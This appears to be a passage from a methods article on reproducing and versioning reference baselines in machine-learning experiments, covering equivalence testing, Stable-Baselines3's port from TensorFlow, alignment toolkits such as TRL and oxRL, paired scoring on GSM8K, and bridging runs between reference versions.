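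A small margin requires many runs. If two programs truly agree, each needs about $17\sigma^2/m^2$ runs for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across runs and $m$ is the margin. For the DPO baseline with a margin of 1 point, this means about ten runs of each program if the standard deviation is 0.75 and almost 90 if it is 2.27. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* reports a comparison of two optimizers in which ten runs of each were enough to establish equivalence within 1 point. With five runs of each, the estimated chance of doing so was only 7%.

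### How developers checked Stable-Baselines3

Stable-Baselines3 is a useful example because its developers had to reproduce an older reference implementation in new code. Its predecessor began as a copy of OpenAI's Baselines library (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, *Stable-Baselines3*, 2021). That code depended on an early version of Google's TensorFlow, so the developers rewrote it in PyTorch.

Stable-Baselines3's developers ran the old and new code and compared the learning curves, which plot reward against training time. For TD3 and SAC, they also compared their code with the original researchers' code, using the same hyperparameters. One round of checks, recorded on the project's issue page, used six seeds each for A2C and PPO and three each for SAC and TD3.

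One difference they found was in RMSProp, the optimizer that A2C uses. It divides each gradient $g$ by its typical recent size $\sqrt{v}$, with a small number $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. TensorFlow adds $\epsilon$ before taking the square root and PyTorch adds it afterwards:

$$\text{TensorFlow: } \frac{g}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \frac{g}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

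With $v = 10^{-8}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, TensorFlow divides by 0.00316 and PyTorch by 0.00011, so PyTorch's step is about 29 times as large. Stable-Baselines3's developers report in their release announcement that changing only $\epsilon$, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$, made a big difference to A2C. The library now includes an optimizer that behaves like TensorFlow's, which its migration guide recommends to users who want to match old results.

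The developers report a close match with the old code, but they judged it from the curves and give no margin. Three seeds are too few to establish equivalence for algorithms this noisy. Automated tests run 95% of the library's code, which helps catch crashes and wrong outputs from single functions. But a test can run a line without detecting that it makes learning slightly worse.

Stable-Baselines3 is still actively maintained, and its *Changelog* lists version 2.9.0, from June 15, 2026, as the latest release. Experimental algorithms go into a separate repository to keep the core small. The library's name alone does not identify a fixed method, because default settings can change between versions. In March 2024, version 2.3.0 raised the default batch size for the TD3 algorithm from 100 to 256. For the DQN algorithm, it cut the default number of steps collected before learning starts from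 50,000 to 100. The developers withdrew version 2.2.0 after someone found a breaking change. A paper should therefore give the version number, and Stable-Baselines3 provides a permanent identifier for citing a specific version.

### What alignment toolkits hold fixed

TRL is a widely used library of training code for methods such as DPO. AlignTune builds on it, while oxRL is a separate framework for comparing methods. The TRL column is based on the description by Lyngkhoi and colleagues, who have an interest in pointing out what TRL lacks.

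| | TRL | AlignTune | oxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | one set of trainers | a choice of TRL or Unsloth | one framework in which only the loss function differs |
| Data | the user's own scripts | shared loading code | one pipeline, with the same order for every method |
| Settings | the user's own scripts | one format for both libraries | published files for each method and model size |
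| Evaluation | the user's own scripts | a built-in link to a common harness | one prescribed protocol |

The Unsloth library speeds up training by replacing parts of Hugging Face's transformers library while a program is running. If a program loads both Unsloth and TRL, TRL may run with the replaced parts, and the result can depend on which library loads first. A list of library versions wouldn't reveal this, because the installed files stay the same. AlignTune prevents the problem by blocking Unsloth whenever the user selects TRL. For runs with other toolkits, the record should include whether the training program loaded Unsloth.

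Lyngkhoi and colleagues trained models with both libraries and concluded that the choice between them does not distort comparisons of methods. They describe the results as comparable but report no equivalence test. Both libraries depend on the transformers library, so comparing their results would not reveal a fault in it.

In oxRL, two training methods can differ only in the loss function, which rules out many accidental differences. But a fault in the shared code affects every method, as the seed fault did. A laboratory could compare methods within oxRL and use TRL to check that oxRL's version of DPO is correct.

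### Running the reference and the new method together

In a comparison, the new method's record should match the reference's except for the part under test. Runs of the two methods should ideally alternate on the same machines, so that a software update halfway through affects both.

Testing both on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that the reference answers 646 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly and the new method answers 686, a gain of 3.0 points. If both are right on 580 questions, the new method alone is right on $n_+ = 106$ and the reference alone on $n_- = 66$. The other questions don't contribute to the gain, and its standard error is

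$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_+ + n_- - \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n}} \approx 0.99 \text{ points}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a standard error of 1.95 points. The gain is about three standard errors in the paired analysis and only one and a half in the unpaired one.

This calculation applies to two trained models. To show that one training method is better than the other, the laboratory also needs several runs of each.

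Pairing runs by seed is less dependable. Two methods given the same seed can see the data in the same order, and if that order affects both scores similarly, the difference between them is less noisy. But in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, the correlation between same-seed scores ranged from −0.51 to +0.80. When the correlation is negative, the unpaired analysis understates the noise, so the wider interval from the paired analysis is the right one.

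### Issuing a new version

A laboratory needs to replace a reference when somebody finds a fault in it, when its software no longer runs or when it has become too easy to beat. It should keep the old record unchanged and give the replacement its own version number. The software's version number is a poor substitute because an update that looks minor can change the defaults, as Stable-Baselines3 did for TD3 between versions 2.2 and 2.3.

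The laboratory should then make a bridging run, training and testing both versions side by side. Suppose ten runs of version 1 average 49.1, ten runs of version 2 average 50.3, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.75. The offset between the versions is +1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.9.

Suppose also that an older method scored 52.0 when version 1 was the reference, 2.9 points more than the reference. How to convert that result for comparison with version 2 depends on why the reference changed. If version 2 only updates the test conditions, and the update affects all methods equally, the older method would now score about 53.2. A new method that scores 53.5 would then lead it by 0.3 points instead of the apparent 1.5, and 0.3 points is less than the uncertainty in the offset alone. If version 2 repairs training code that only the reference used, the older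 method's score stays at 52.0, and its gain over the reference falls to 1.7 points.

Along with the offset, the laboratory should publish a list of earlier results, each marked as affected, unaffected or unknown. For example, results from a paper that used DeepSpeed but doesn't give the relevant settings should be marked unknown.

### When one offset does not fit every method

Correcting every old score with an offset measured on only one method can go wrong, as Li's results for 7-billion-parameter models show. Suppose the old version of the reference uses the strict rule for finding the final number in an answer, and the new version uses the lenient one. A laboratory that measured the offset only for DPO would get +1.14 points and add that to every old score.

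| Method | Old score | New score, estimated with DPO's offset | New score, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.42 | 77.56 | 80.29 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 81.35 | 82.49 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 82.49 | 83.09 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 85.82 | 86.96 | 80.97 |

The estimates put SimPO 2.0 points ahead of DPO, but it is actually 4.0 points behind. Noise between training runs can't explain the error, because both rules scored the same models.

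The untrained model can have a very different offset too. At 3 billion parameters, it scored 10.69 under the strict rule and 62.93 under the lenient one, while a DPO run scored 16.45 and 42.91. DPO raised the score by 5.8 points under the strict rule and lowered it by 20.0 under the lenient one. A bridging run should therefore include the untrained model and several different kinds of training method. If their offsets agree within a margin set in advance, one published offset is enough. Otherwise each method needs its own, and old scores for methods outside the bridging run are not comparable with new ones.

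Offsets can also differ by chance. When Li repaired the seed fault at 1.5 billion parameters, SFT's score changed by −0.30 points, DPO's by −2.10 and SimPO's by −4.77. These differences don't justify separate offsets, because the repair only allowed the seed to change the data order, and the old order was as valid as any other. Each old score is therefore equivalent to a single run. DPO's change has a standard error of about 0.86 points, and with a spread estimated from three runs, the change would have to exceed 3.7 points to be significant. The right correction here is to mark the old scores as single runs and publish no offset.

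### Costs and limits

The procedure is cheap for small models. According to Li, one DPO run on a single GPU takes 20 minutes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about six hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, which comes to $1 and $18 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour. Ten runs in independent code and ten of each version for the bridging run make 30 runs in total. These would cost about $30 for the smaller model and $540 for the larger one, plus the cost of testing.

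For much larger models, a laboratory may be able to afford full reruns only at a small scale. Some faults won't show up at that scale because they depend on memory-saving settings that small models don't need. Comparing a single update at full size can catch some of these faults.

Old software eventually stops running. Stable-Baselines3 dropped support for Python 3.9 in April 2026, and in June it raised its minimum PyTorch version from 2.3 to 2.8 because of a security flaw. In 2024, a change in one release prevented saved models from loading under an older PyTorch until the developers reversed it. Its predecessor, Stable Baselines, has been in maintenance mode since at least April 2021, when its *Changelog* told users to switch to Stable-Baselines3.

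A container, a stored copy of the whole software environment, can postpone the problem, but it can also preserve old security flaws, and it still needs a compatible GPU and driver. Laboratories should test containers as well, since Stable-Baselines3's GPU container at one point lacked the GPU version of PyTorch. It is best to make the bridging run while the old software still works, and to keep the trained weights and raw answers so that others can rescore the old reference without its training code. Huang and colleagues report that the reference code for IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, was no longer maintained and its raw results were unavailable, so researchers who wanted to compare a new version with it had to repeat the experiments in other libraries.

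Measurement error in a fixed reference's score also affects every comparison with it. With a standard deviation of 0.75, the average of Li's three runs has a standard error of 0.43 points. If the true average is 0.4 points higher than the recorded one, every new method's gain is overstated by 0.4 points, though the order of the new methods doesn't change. Using 20 runs instead of three would reduce the standard error to 0.17.

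Finally, researchers can gradually tune their methods to beat one reference on one set of questions. Suppose 20 groups each test a method that is exactly as good as the reference, with a standard error of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 1.9 points, and it is the most likely to be published. Later groups may copy its settings and adjust them on the same questions. To limit this, maintainers can keep some questions private, or write new ones for each version and rescore both the reference and the leading methods. If a method's lead mostly disappears on the new questions, much of it came from fitting the old ones or from luck.
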